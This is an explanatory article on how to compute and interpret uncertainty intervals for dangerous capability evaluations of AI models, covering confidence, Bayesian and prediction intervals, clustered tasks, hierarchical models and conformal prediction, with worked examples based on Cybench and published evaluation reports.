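# Uncertainty intervals for dangerous capability evaluations of AI models

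## What an interval around a test score claims

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that act or carry out research on their own. Most evaluations produce a score, such as the share of tasks a model solved. The score comes from a limited number of tasks under one set of conditions, so it has some error. An uncertainty interval is a range of values that shows how large that error might be.

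*Cybench* (2024), a public set of 40 professional-level cybersecurity tasks, is a typical test. Each task is a "capture the flag" exercise in which the contestant has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Meta used the set to test Code World Model, a coding model it was about to release, and three open models that anyone could already download. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 tasks in at least one of ten attempts, and the other three solved 7, 10 and 11. Meta concluded from these and other tests that the release would add little to existing risk. It printed 95% intervals beside its multiple-choice results but not beside the 40-task counts. The usual 95% interval around 10 of 40 runs from about 12% to 38%, which includes all four models' scores.

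Scores like these matter because developers attach consequences to them. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. Companies favor such thresholds partly because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Developers usually state the threshold in words, for instance as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a developer picks a suite of tasks that it believes captures the capability, then maps the threshold to a measurable score on that suite. Developers typically use a result below that score to argue that the model needs no mitigations.

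An interval that is too narrow can make a model look clearly below the threshold when it is not, so the developer doesn't add safeguards. If intervals are so wide that every model's straddles the threshold, the developer must either treat every model as dangerous or ignore the intervals. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from a Washington think tank, warns against over-restricting models with cyber skills, because defenders use the same skills to find and patch flaws. The two mistakes may not be equally serious. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers missing a harmful capability worse than doing some extra testing, and notes that small differences in score matter more as a model nears a threshold.

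### Twelve tasks out of forty

Suppose a model attempts 40 cyber tasks, once each, and solves 12. Its observed success rate is 12/40, or 30%. If the tasks are independent random draws from a large stock of similar tasks, the standard error (the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one) is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points.

About 95% of a bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.072, or about 16% to 44%. Formulas better suited to small samples give slightly different endpoints.

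A confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain a fixed unknown quantity in a stated share of repeated studies. Here the unknown quantity is the model's success rate on the whole stock of tasks. The 95% describes the method. If many evaluators each drew 40 tasks and did this arithmetic, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 16% and 44%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jerzy Neyman, who invented the method, rejecting that reading. Once an evaluator has computed an interval, the true rate is either in it or not, and the method cannot show which. Few people read intervals this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues,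 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistics. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six.

Most people want to read a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true success rate. That reading is correct for a Bayesian credible interval, which is calculated by using the data to update a prior, a statement of what the evaluator believed beforehand. An evaluator who starts out treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gets a 95% credible interval of about 18% to 45% from 12 successes in 40 tasks. A different prior gives a different interval. Someone whose experience with earlier models amounts to a prior centered on 15%, with the weight of 20 tasks, gets about 15% to 37% from the same results. The 95%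 is therefore a degree of belief, and it is only as good as the prior and the model of the data.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain an outcome not yet observed, with a stated probability. Let the outcome be the same model's score on 40 fresh tasks from the same stock. Two errors now come in, because chance affected the first score and will affect the second. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024), in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, set out the rule: estimate the variance of each score, add the two, and take the square root. For the example this gives

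√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 40) = 0.102,

and 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.102 is about 10% to 50%, or anywhere from 4 to 20 tasks solved. (This is the simplest of several methods. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) cites numerical studies in which it missed more often than it should, so the figures are approximate.) The 95% here refers to pairs of tests. Over many pairs, the range computed from the first score would contain the second about 95% of the time.

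People often use a confidence interval as if it predicted where a repeat's result would fall. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, simulated 50,000 pairs of original and repeat samples. When the two samples were the same size, the original's 95% confidence interval contained the repeat's result only 83–84% of the time. The difference between two scores like the one in the 40-task example has a standard deviation √2 times the standard error of one score. A margin of 1.96 standard errors is therefore only 1.39 standard deviations of the difference, which covers about 83% of a normal distribution. This matters near a threshold. If a developer had set its line at 20 of 40 tasks, the prediction interval would reach it, while the confidence interval from the same data would end below it.

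Any type of interval can be checked against what happens. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value or later outcome, compared with the stated share. If an evaluator has issued twenty 95% prediction intervals and fourteen contained the later score, coverage is 70%. Calibration is the broader agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. The 50% intervals should contain the outcome about half the time, the 90% intervals about nine times in ten, and so on. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes. They recommend seeking the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated.

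A procedure for computing intervals can have the coverage it is supposed to have and still be uninformative. Morey and colleagues give the example of a procedure that returns the whole number line half the time and an empty interval the other half. It has exactly 50% coverage but is useless. Gneiting and colleagues give a less contrived example. They simulated a weather forecaster who ignores the current weather and issues the same long-run distribution every day. This forecaster passes a standard calibration check as well as an ideal forecaster does. Similarly, an evaluator could give every new model the same wide interval, based on the scores of all past models. These intervals might have good coverage for years without providing any information about the specific model being tested.

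### Five quantities an interval might be meant to contain

All of this assumes a target quantity, the exact thing an interval is meant to contain. AI evaluators often don't state it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind such tests, traces many of their failures to treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. For the model that solved 12 of 40, there are at least five possible targets, each harder to cover than the one before.

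The easiest case is a rerun of the same 40 tasks. Only randomness in the model's output can change the result, and we can't tell from a score of 12 out of 40 how much randomness there is. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and never the other 28, the rerun will give 12 again and the correct interval has no width. If it has a 30% chance on every task, the rerun will vary as much as a fresh set of tasks would, and the interval is the full 10% to 50%. Telling these two possibilities apart requires repeated attempts at each task. Meta cautions that the intervals on its biology results combine uncertainty from the limited number of questions with variation between a model's answers to the same question.

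An interval can also describe how a model would perform on new tasks of the same kind, as the 16% to 44% and 10% to 50% intervals do. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, formally separates this from performance on a fixed list of questions. What counts as the same kind depends on how the tasks were chosen. The *Cybench* tasks came from a handful of hacking competitions and were not a random sample of all the cyber tasks that matter. The intervals therefore apply to tasks that similar organizers would have chosen by a similar process, but may not apply to break-ins at a hospital.

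Changing the prompt or scaffold also changes the quantity being estimated. The prompt is the wording of the instructions, and the scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. All 40 results came from the same setup, so they can't show what the model would have scored with a different prompt or scaffold. The standard error is computed from the spread among tasks, so it leaves out variation between setups.

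The best performance that anyone could elicit is even harder to estimate. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. For misuse, this best performance is often what matters, since an attacker can keep trying after the evaluator has stopped. Meta gave its models only two basic tools, acknowledged that richer scaffolding might bring out more capability, and did not test what a malicious user could achieve by retraining the model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with later ones. The interval was built around the average performance under the evaluator's setup, not the maximum under any setup. Its lower end still works as a lower bound, because the best possible setup does at least as well as the evaluator's, but its upper end of 44% is not an upper bound on the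 best performance. The difference between the performance obtained and the best obtainable is called the elicitation gap.

The last target is a later model, or the same model in real-world use. Prediction intervals like those computed above assume that both samples come from the same population, as Contini and colleagues stress, and a successor model is almost by definition a different population. Real use also involves things that the test left out, among which Meta lists realistic corporate networks, detection software and defenders who respond. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that every such extension needs its own evidence. For example, one study might show that scores on coding exercises predict success at fixing bugs in large programs, and another that this success predicts results at particular workplaces. Together they support a prediction from exercise scores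 to workplace results only if the second study sampled the cases that the first study's conclusion covers, and if the final estimate includes the uncertainty from both steps. Adding more subjects to the original test does not provide this evidence.

### Error that more tasks remove, and error that they leave

The first two targets mostly involve sampling error, which comes from testing a limited number of tasks and attempts and shrinks as evaluators add more. The other three also involve systematic error, which pushes every measurement in the same direction and does not shrink with more data. A missing tool lowers the score on every task that needs it. Scores also fall when a model tends to refuse, or to offer general advice where it should act, as Meta saw in several responses from one of its comparison models. Systematic error can also raise scores, for instance when the test tasks have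 leaked into the training data.

Suppose the example model would solve 42% of such tasks with better tools, but its observed rate stays at 30% as the number of tasks grows. The test then understates the model's success rate by 12 points. The last column below combines this systematic error with the standard error, as the square root of (systematic error squared + standard error squared).

| Tasks | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Typical distance from 42% |
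|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 points | 16% to 44% | 14.0 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 26% to 34% | 12.2 points |
| 4,000 | 0.7 points | 29% to 31% | 12.0 points |

Using a hundred times as many tasks cut the sampling error by nine tenths but the total error by only about a seventh. The interval also became a worse guide to the better-equipped model's score. At 40 tasks it was wide enough to include that model's 42%, more or less by luck, but at 400 tasks it was too narrow to include it.

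Actual test data show the same ceiling. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. They split the variation in results into parts due to the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. For ranking models on a single benchmark, their formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s)),

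where M is the variance of lasting differences between models, T the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, S the same for particular scaffolds, R the remaining noise, t the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. As t grows without limit, the terms with T and R vanish and S/s stays. With the few scaffolds in their data, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability also depended heavily on the claim. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

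The scaffold term shrinks if evaluators test with more scaffolds, so whether an error is systematic depends partly on what they vary. Scaffold error matters more for thresholds than for rankings. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change their ranking, which is why the formula has no term for this effect, but it moves each score ten points relative to a fixed threshold.

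Four views of how to state the uncertainty start from this difficulty. The first is that evaluators should compute intervals from the test data, using statistics that suit the test's design. The second is that they should calibrate intervals on past prediction errors, for instance by conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from the ranked errors of earlier predictions. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, the assumption that past and future cases could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. The third is that forecasters should state intervals for results that will later become known, and be scored with penalties for width and for misses. Forecasters can use judgment about elicitation or the next model that no formula contains. The fourth is that evaluators should state bounds and declare the assumptions behind them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous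 capabilities* (2024) similarly treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on what AI systems can do, and anyone who wants an upper bound must name the assumptions that support it. The four views differ on which of the five targets an interval should contain and on what should justify the 95% figure: the way the tasks were drawn, a record of past errors, a forecaster's incentives, or an argument that others can inspect. They also differ on whether past models are a fair guide to the next one and whether anyone can put a probability on systematic error.

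## The case for computing intervals from the test data

The simplest argument for computing intervals from the test data is that an evaluation is an experiment. Pollsters, crop scientists and drug companies have long had to state the error of small, noisy samples, and their methods also apply to evaluations. Anyone who has the task-by-task results can recompute such an interval and get the same answer. Statisticians can also check a method before anyone relies on it. They choose a true success rate, simulate tests of a model with that rate, and count how often the intervals contain it. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration already requires confidence intervals from companies that seek approval for AI medical devices.

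### Treating questions as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard methods for language models. Miller supposes that the questions in a test are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score over that population. The score on any one question is

s = x + ε,

where x is the model's average score on that question over many attempts and ε is the luck of a single attempt. The standard error of the average score is then √(variance of s / n), where n is the number of questions. If every score is 0 or 1, this is essentially the formula that gave 7.2 percentage points for 12 tasks out of 40.

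The formula assumes that the evaluator drew each question independently, which is often false. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error:

√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions from the same group. When a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the products cancel out, leaving SE.

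The correction for clustering can be large. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats 250 math problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times as large. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on the reading tests.

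Part of the error comes from luck on individual attempts, and repeated attempts reduce it. With K attempts at each question, the variance of the average score is

(variance of x + average variance of ε / K) / n.

Suppose that in the 40-task example, differences between tasks account for 0.14 of the total variance of 0.21 per task, and luck accounts for the other 0.07. The standard error is 7.2 points with one attempt per task and 6.1 with ten. Even with unlimited attempts it would be 5.9, because the evaluator would still have only 40 tasks.

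Miller warns against two shortcuts. Counting every attempt as a separate question makes the sample look larger than it is, by a factor of K if each question is attempted K times. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, changes the model being tested and can shift its score. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 33% to 100%, so its average score is 67%. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, and the average rises to 75%.

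Developers often argue that a new model is no more capable than existing ones, so the uncertainty in the difference between models' scores matters too. If two models take the same test, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question and computing the standard error of the differences. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this method gives half the variance that treating the scores as independent would.

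Published averages don't allow a question-by-question comparison of models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the averages of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and some gaps will look real by chance. After a correction for this, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were too small to rule out chance. Question-by-question results might have shown whether some of those three gaps were real.

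Evaluators can use the same mathematics to calculate in advance what differences a test can detect. By Miller's formula, they need about 727 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, if the scores contain no luck, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. (Miller gives 969 because of an arithmetic error in the variance.) With Miller's illustrative figures for luck added, a test of 40 tasks attempted once each would reliably detect only differences of about 29 points or more. Ten attempts per task would lower this to about 15 points. The four models that Meta compared on *Cybench* were at most 10 points apart. Meta counted tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but a test of this size could easily miss a moderate difference.

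### Small tests and scores of zero

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that evaluations need error bars but object to computing them this way for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Specialized tests are often that small because expert-written tasks are expensive.

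They simulated the problem. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates error by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short. (METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, uses a form of bootstrap for its time-horizon intervals.)

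The modest shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all success rates. The usual formula does far worse near 0%, where many dangerous capability results lie. If a model fails all 40 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1 / 40) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A model with a true success rate of 2% will fail all 40 tasks about 45% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 55% of the time.

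Three alternatives avoid this. The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate for the true rate, rather than from the observed rate. It keeps every rate θ for which

|observed rate − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

For a result of 0 out of 40, the interval runs from 0% to 8.8%. A true rate of 8.8% has a standard error of 4.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 8.8 points, which is the distance from the observed rate of 0%.

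The exact interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the rate at which the observed result or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Its lower end is the rate at which the observed result or a higher one would have that same chance. Coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate, but the intervals are somewhat wider.

The last alternative is a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior. After k successes in n tasks, the distribution for the true rate is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), a standard curve between 0 and 1. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution.

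| Method | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 15.8% to 44.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 18.1% to 45.4% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Exact | 16.6% to 46.5% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 18.1% to 45.5% | 0.1% to 8.6% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a result of 12 out of 40, where it moves each endpoint by at most about two and a half percentage points, but for 0 out of 40 it determines whether there is an interval.

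A claim that a model lacks a capability needs only an upper bound, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% on one side. A model with true rate p fails all 40 tasks with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%.

A model that succeeds on 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 40. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, and a model must fail 299 tasks without a success before the bound drops below 1%. Repeated attempts at the same tasks can't replace additional tasks. An evaluator who made ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks and counted 400 failures would get a bound of 0.7%, but a model that lacks the skill for a task will usually fail all ten attempts, so the 400 failures may contain little more information about new tasks than 40 would.

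Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score, and consider the exact interval too wide in practice. Other comparisons broadly agree. In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the usual interval's coverage was consistently below the 95% target. The Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 percentage points of the target, but fell to 89% in an extreme case with 11 items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ranks the Wilson interval and a related Bayesian interval best for pass-or-fail data, using a score that combines width with a penalty for missing the true value.

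No sample size makes the usual formula reliable in general, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a threshold. In medical imaging, André and colleagues found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the performance measure and how the results were averaged. Evaluators have little reason to keep using the usual formula for pass-or-fail scores, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute and give nearly the same answer in large samples.

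### Tasks from a few sources

Grouped tasks are a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests in which questions came in groups, each with its own success rate. In small tests, Miller's clustered standard errors didn't restore the target coverage, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups did. That model had an advantage because it had the same structure as the process that generated the data, but its coverage stayed close to the target even when they drew the true success rates from distributions that didn't match its prior.

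*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with real model answers. One experiment used school math problems generated from templates, with many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and computed ordinary 95% intervals for a small math model's score. When the 100 problems came from 100 templates, 99% of the intervals contained the score on the full pool. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, only 51% did. The intervals were about equally wide, but the scores varied more than three times as much with 10 templates.

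The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. For the math templates ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. Coding tasks were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, a typical ρ was below 0.04.

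Cyber tasks taken from a few hacking competitions have the same structure, though their ρ is unknown. If the 40 tasks in the running example came from four competitions, ten from each, and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. The standard error would grow from 7.2 to 12.1 points, and the 95% interval would widen from 16–44% to 6–54%.

An evaluator can't reliably estimate ρ from four competitions. The cluster bootstrap, a common approach that resamples whole groups of tasks, is also unreliable when there are few groups. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two projects, 53% of its intervals contained the score on all 500 tasks. When all 40 came from one project, none did, because resampling a single group returns the same group every time. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from separate, earlier data and widened the ordinary intervals to match, coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on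 the concentrated math and programming tests.

The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage for these scores was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Misuse evaluations often use this type of score; Meta, for example, used one on *Cybench*.

### Hierarchical models

Groups, repeated attempts and small samples usually occur together, and a hierarchical model handles all three in one calculation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built for its evaluations. A single attempt at an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so the institute wanted a method that works with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

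For a model tested on several categories of task, the simplest version has three levels:

- The number of successes in category j follows a binomial distribution with success rate pⱼ.
- The log-odds of each rate, log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)), come from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Log-odds can take any value, so the bell curve never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%.
- μ and σ have priors of their own.

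A computer then draws thousands of combinations of pⱼ, μ and σ in proportion to how well they fit the data and the priors. The interval for each quantity is a range that contains 95% of its drawn values.

The middle level uses results from all the categories to estimate each one, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose the 40 cyber tasks fall into five categories of eight, and the model solves 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 of them. Separate estimates would range from 12.5% to 62.5%, each based on only eight tasks. A rough calculation from the spread of these results suggests giving the overall average of 30% as much weight as about ten extra tasks in each category, three of them solved. The estimate for the best category then falls from 62.5% to (5 + 3)/(8 + 10) = 44%, and the estimate for the two worst rises from 12.5% to 22%. If the categories had differed more, the overall average would have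 had less weight.

Partial pooling usually reduces error, because extreme results in small samples are partly luck. But it is risky for dangerous capabilities, because a model may really be much better at one type of attack than at the others, and pooling will pull that score down until there is enough data to outweigh the prior. The prior for σ controls how strongly this happens. In the first example by Luettgau and colleagues, the prior puts 95% of its weight on values of σ below about 0.2, or roughly 5 percentage points for a success rate near 50%. That did little harm with thousands of answers per category, but with only eight tasks per category, such a prior would make the category estimates nearly identical.

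That first example had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, all answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning estimate because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domain estimates, and its interval included both. The hierarchical estimate is more appropriate if "overall" includes kinds of task that the test left out, although two domains provide very little evidence about others.

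Luettgau and colleagues also use thresholds to argue for the method. If a developer sets a threshold of 25% correct, they ask, is 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous? A Bayesian model instead gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. For 12 correct out of 40 and a uniform prior, that probability is about 79%. With the more skeptical prior from the previous section, centered on 15% and weighted as 20 tasks, it is about 48%. Because the result depends on the prior, an evaluator who reports such a probability also has to report and defend the prior. Luettgau and colleagues consider this an advantage, because others can criticize a written assumption.

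One of their rules is unsafe for small tests. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. If a new model's interval from 40 tasks is 18% to 45% and an older model's is 40% to 42%, the rule treats them as equivalent, even though the new model's true rate could be 20 points lower. The result shows only that the new model's test was imprecise, so a developer could satisfy the rule by testing less.

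When a model attempts each task several times, the interval should also account for variation in its success rate. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, usually with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A binomial model predicts more results in between, so they used a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary, and it fitted the data better. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, likewise found that a beta-binomial model fitted much better on a mathematics contest and a test of tool use. They note that results from repeated evaluations, especially of agents, often vary more than binomial sampling predicts.

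### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST has officially backed this approach. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name two of the targets described earlier. For a rerun of the same tasks, they use "benchmark accuracy", meaning performance on the test's fixed questions. For new tasks of the same kind, they use "generalized accuracy", meaning performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test.

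In the example with ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, luck contributed 0.07 to the variance and differences between tasks contributed 0.14. Only luck adds uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so the standard error is √(0.07/400) = 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 27% to 33%. For generalized accuracy, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty too, which raises the standard error to √((0.14 + 0.07/10)/40) = 6.1 points and widens the interval to 18% to 42%. Both intervals are correct, but a reader who sees only "30%, ± 3 points" may think it applies to cyber tasks in general.

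NIST tested these ideas on 22 frontier models and three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual exam). The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. NIST points out that some pairs of models may differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population those questions represent.

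NIST prefers a generalized linear mixed model, a family that includes hierarchical models like the one in *HiBayES*. It estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, using results from all 22 language models to estimate each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave about the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, and NIST claims this benefit only when the statistical model is well specified. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a test with 40 tasks and four models has much less data for this than NIST had.

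The same statistical model separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical arguments. Their results on the table task varied less between attempts but more between questions. To get more precision, an evaluator would therefore add new questions to the table task, but might gain more from repeated attempts on the logic task. The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels.

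### Variation that the test never sampled

All of these methods estimate error from variation in the data, so their intervals can account only for what the evaluator varied. Repeated attempts account for variation between reruns, and many tasks from many sources account for variation between tasks of the same kind. The intervals can also account for changes of prompt or scaffold if the evaluator tests several and adds them to the statistical model as another level. Such changes can shift scores considerably, but few evaluators test enough of them. Hardy and colleagues analyzed nine agent benchmarks from one public leaderboard, each with only two or three scaffolds. The estimated agreement between model rankings under different scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

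Testing two scaffolds gives very little information about how much scaffolds differ, just as two software projects gave little information about how much projects differ in Qiu's data. With a single scaffold, a hierarchical model can still produce an interval, but the prior will determine how much width it adds for differences between scaffolds. Evaluators have no population to sample from if they want to estimate the best performance that anyone could elicit, or the performance of next year's model. For example, they can't randomly sample scaffolds that attackers haven't written yet.

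The assumption of random sampling is also weaker than it looks for new tasks. Miller calls the population of questions hypothetical, and test designers don't draw from it at random. They choose tasks they can obtain, that a computer can grade and that current models don't all solve. In Qiu's programming experiment, choosing projects with equal probability, rather than in proportion to their number of tasks, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this bias, but that was possible only because Qiu had the full list of 500 tasks and knew how hard each one was. Nobody has such a list for cyberattacks or for the steps in making a biological weapon.

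## The case for calibrating intervals on past prediction errors

Evaluators can't sample next year's models, but they can check how far off their earlier predictions were. Suppose an evaluator predicts each new model's score on the 40 cyber tasks before running the test, then records the error. Each error reflects everything that made the result differ from the prediction, including luck, a changed scaffold and surprises from training, so the evaluator doesn't have to list these causes or estimate them separately.

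Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, turns such a record into a prediction interval with guaranteed coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known shape, and that the guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones. It holds even if the predictions are bad, although bad predictions make the intervals wide.

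### Ranking past errors

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit a prediction method on one set of past models.
2. Apply it to n other past models, and record the absolute error |actual score − predicted score| for each.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable miss rate.
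4. Predict the new model's score, then add and subtract the error from step 3.

With 19 past errors and a 90% target, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the four largest errors were 11, 13, 16 and 24 points, the 18th smallest error is 16 points. A prediction of 30% then gets an interval of 14% to 46%. For a 95% target, k = 19, so the evaluator uses the largest error, 24 points, and gets an interval of 6% to 54%.

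The proof takes only a few lines. Consider all 20 errors together, the 19 past ones and the one still to come, and assume that no two are equal. If the order of the cases carries no information, the new error is equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The interval contains the new score exactly when the new error is among the 18 smallest. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. In general,

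coverage = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

and rounding k up adds at most 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

The rule needs at least 1/α − 1 past errors, because k can't be larger than n. That is 9 errors for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. An evaluator with only eight errors would need the ninth smallest for a 90% interval. Since there isn't one, the only interval with the guarantee is the whole scale from 0% to 100%.

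The assumption about order is called exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. So do names drawn from a hat without replacement, even though each draw affects the next. Test scores tend to rise from one generation of models to the next, so the scores are not exchangeable. But the proof uses only the ranks of the errors, and if the prediction method captures the upward trend, its errors could still be exchangeable.

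*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that any method with guaranteed coverage for every exchangeable sequence must be a form of conformal prediction, so evaluators who assume only exchangeability have no alternative if they want that guarantee. The paper also describes the full version of the method, which helps when past models are scarce because it uses all of them both to fit the prediction method and to rank the errors. The evaluator tries each possible score for the new model, refits the prediction method with that score included, and keeps the score if its error is not among the largest.

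### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over all the cases an evaluator might predict. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. Intervals that always contain the true value in the large group and never in the small one have 90% coverage. An evaluator who mostly predicts coding scores and occasionally virology scores could therefore meet the target while missing every virology result.

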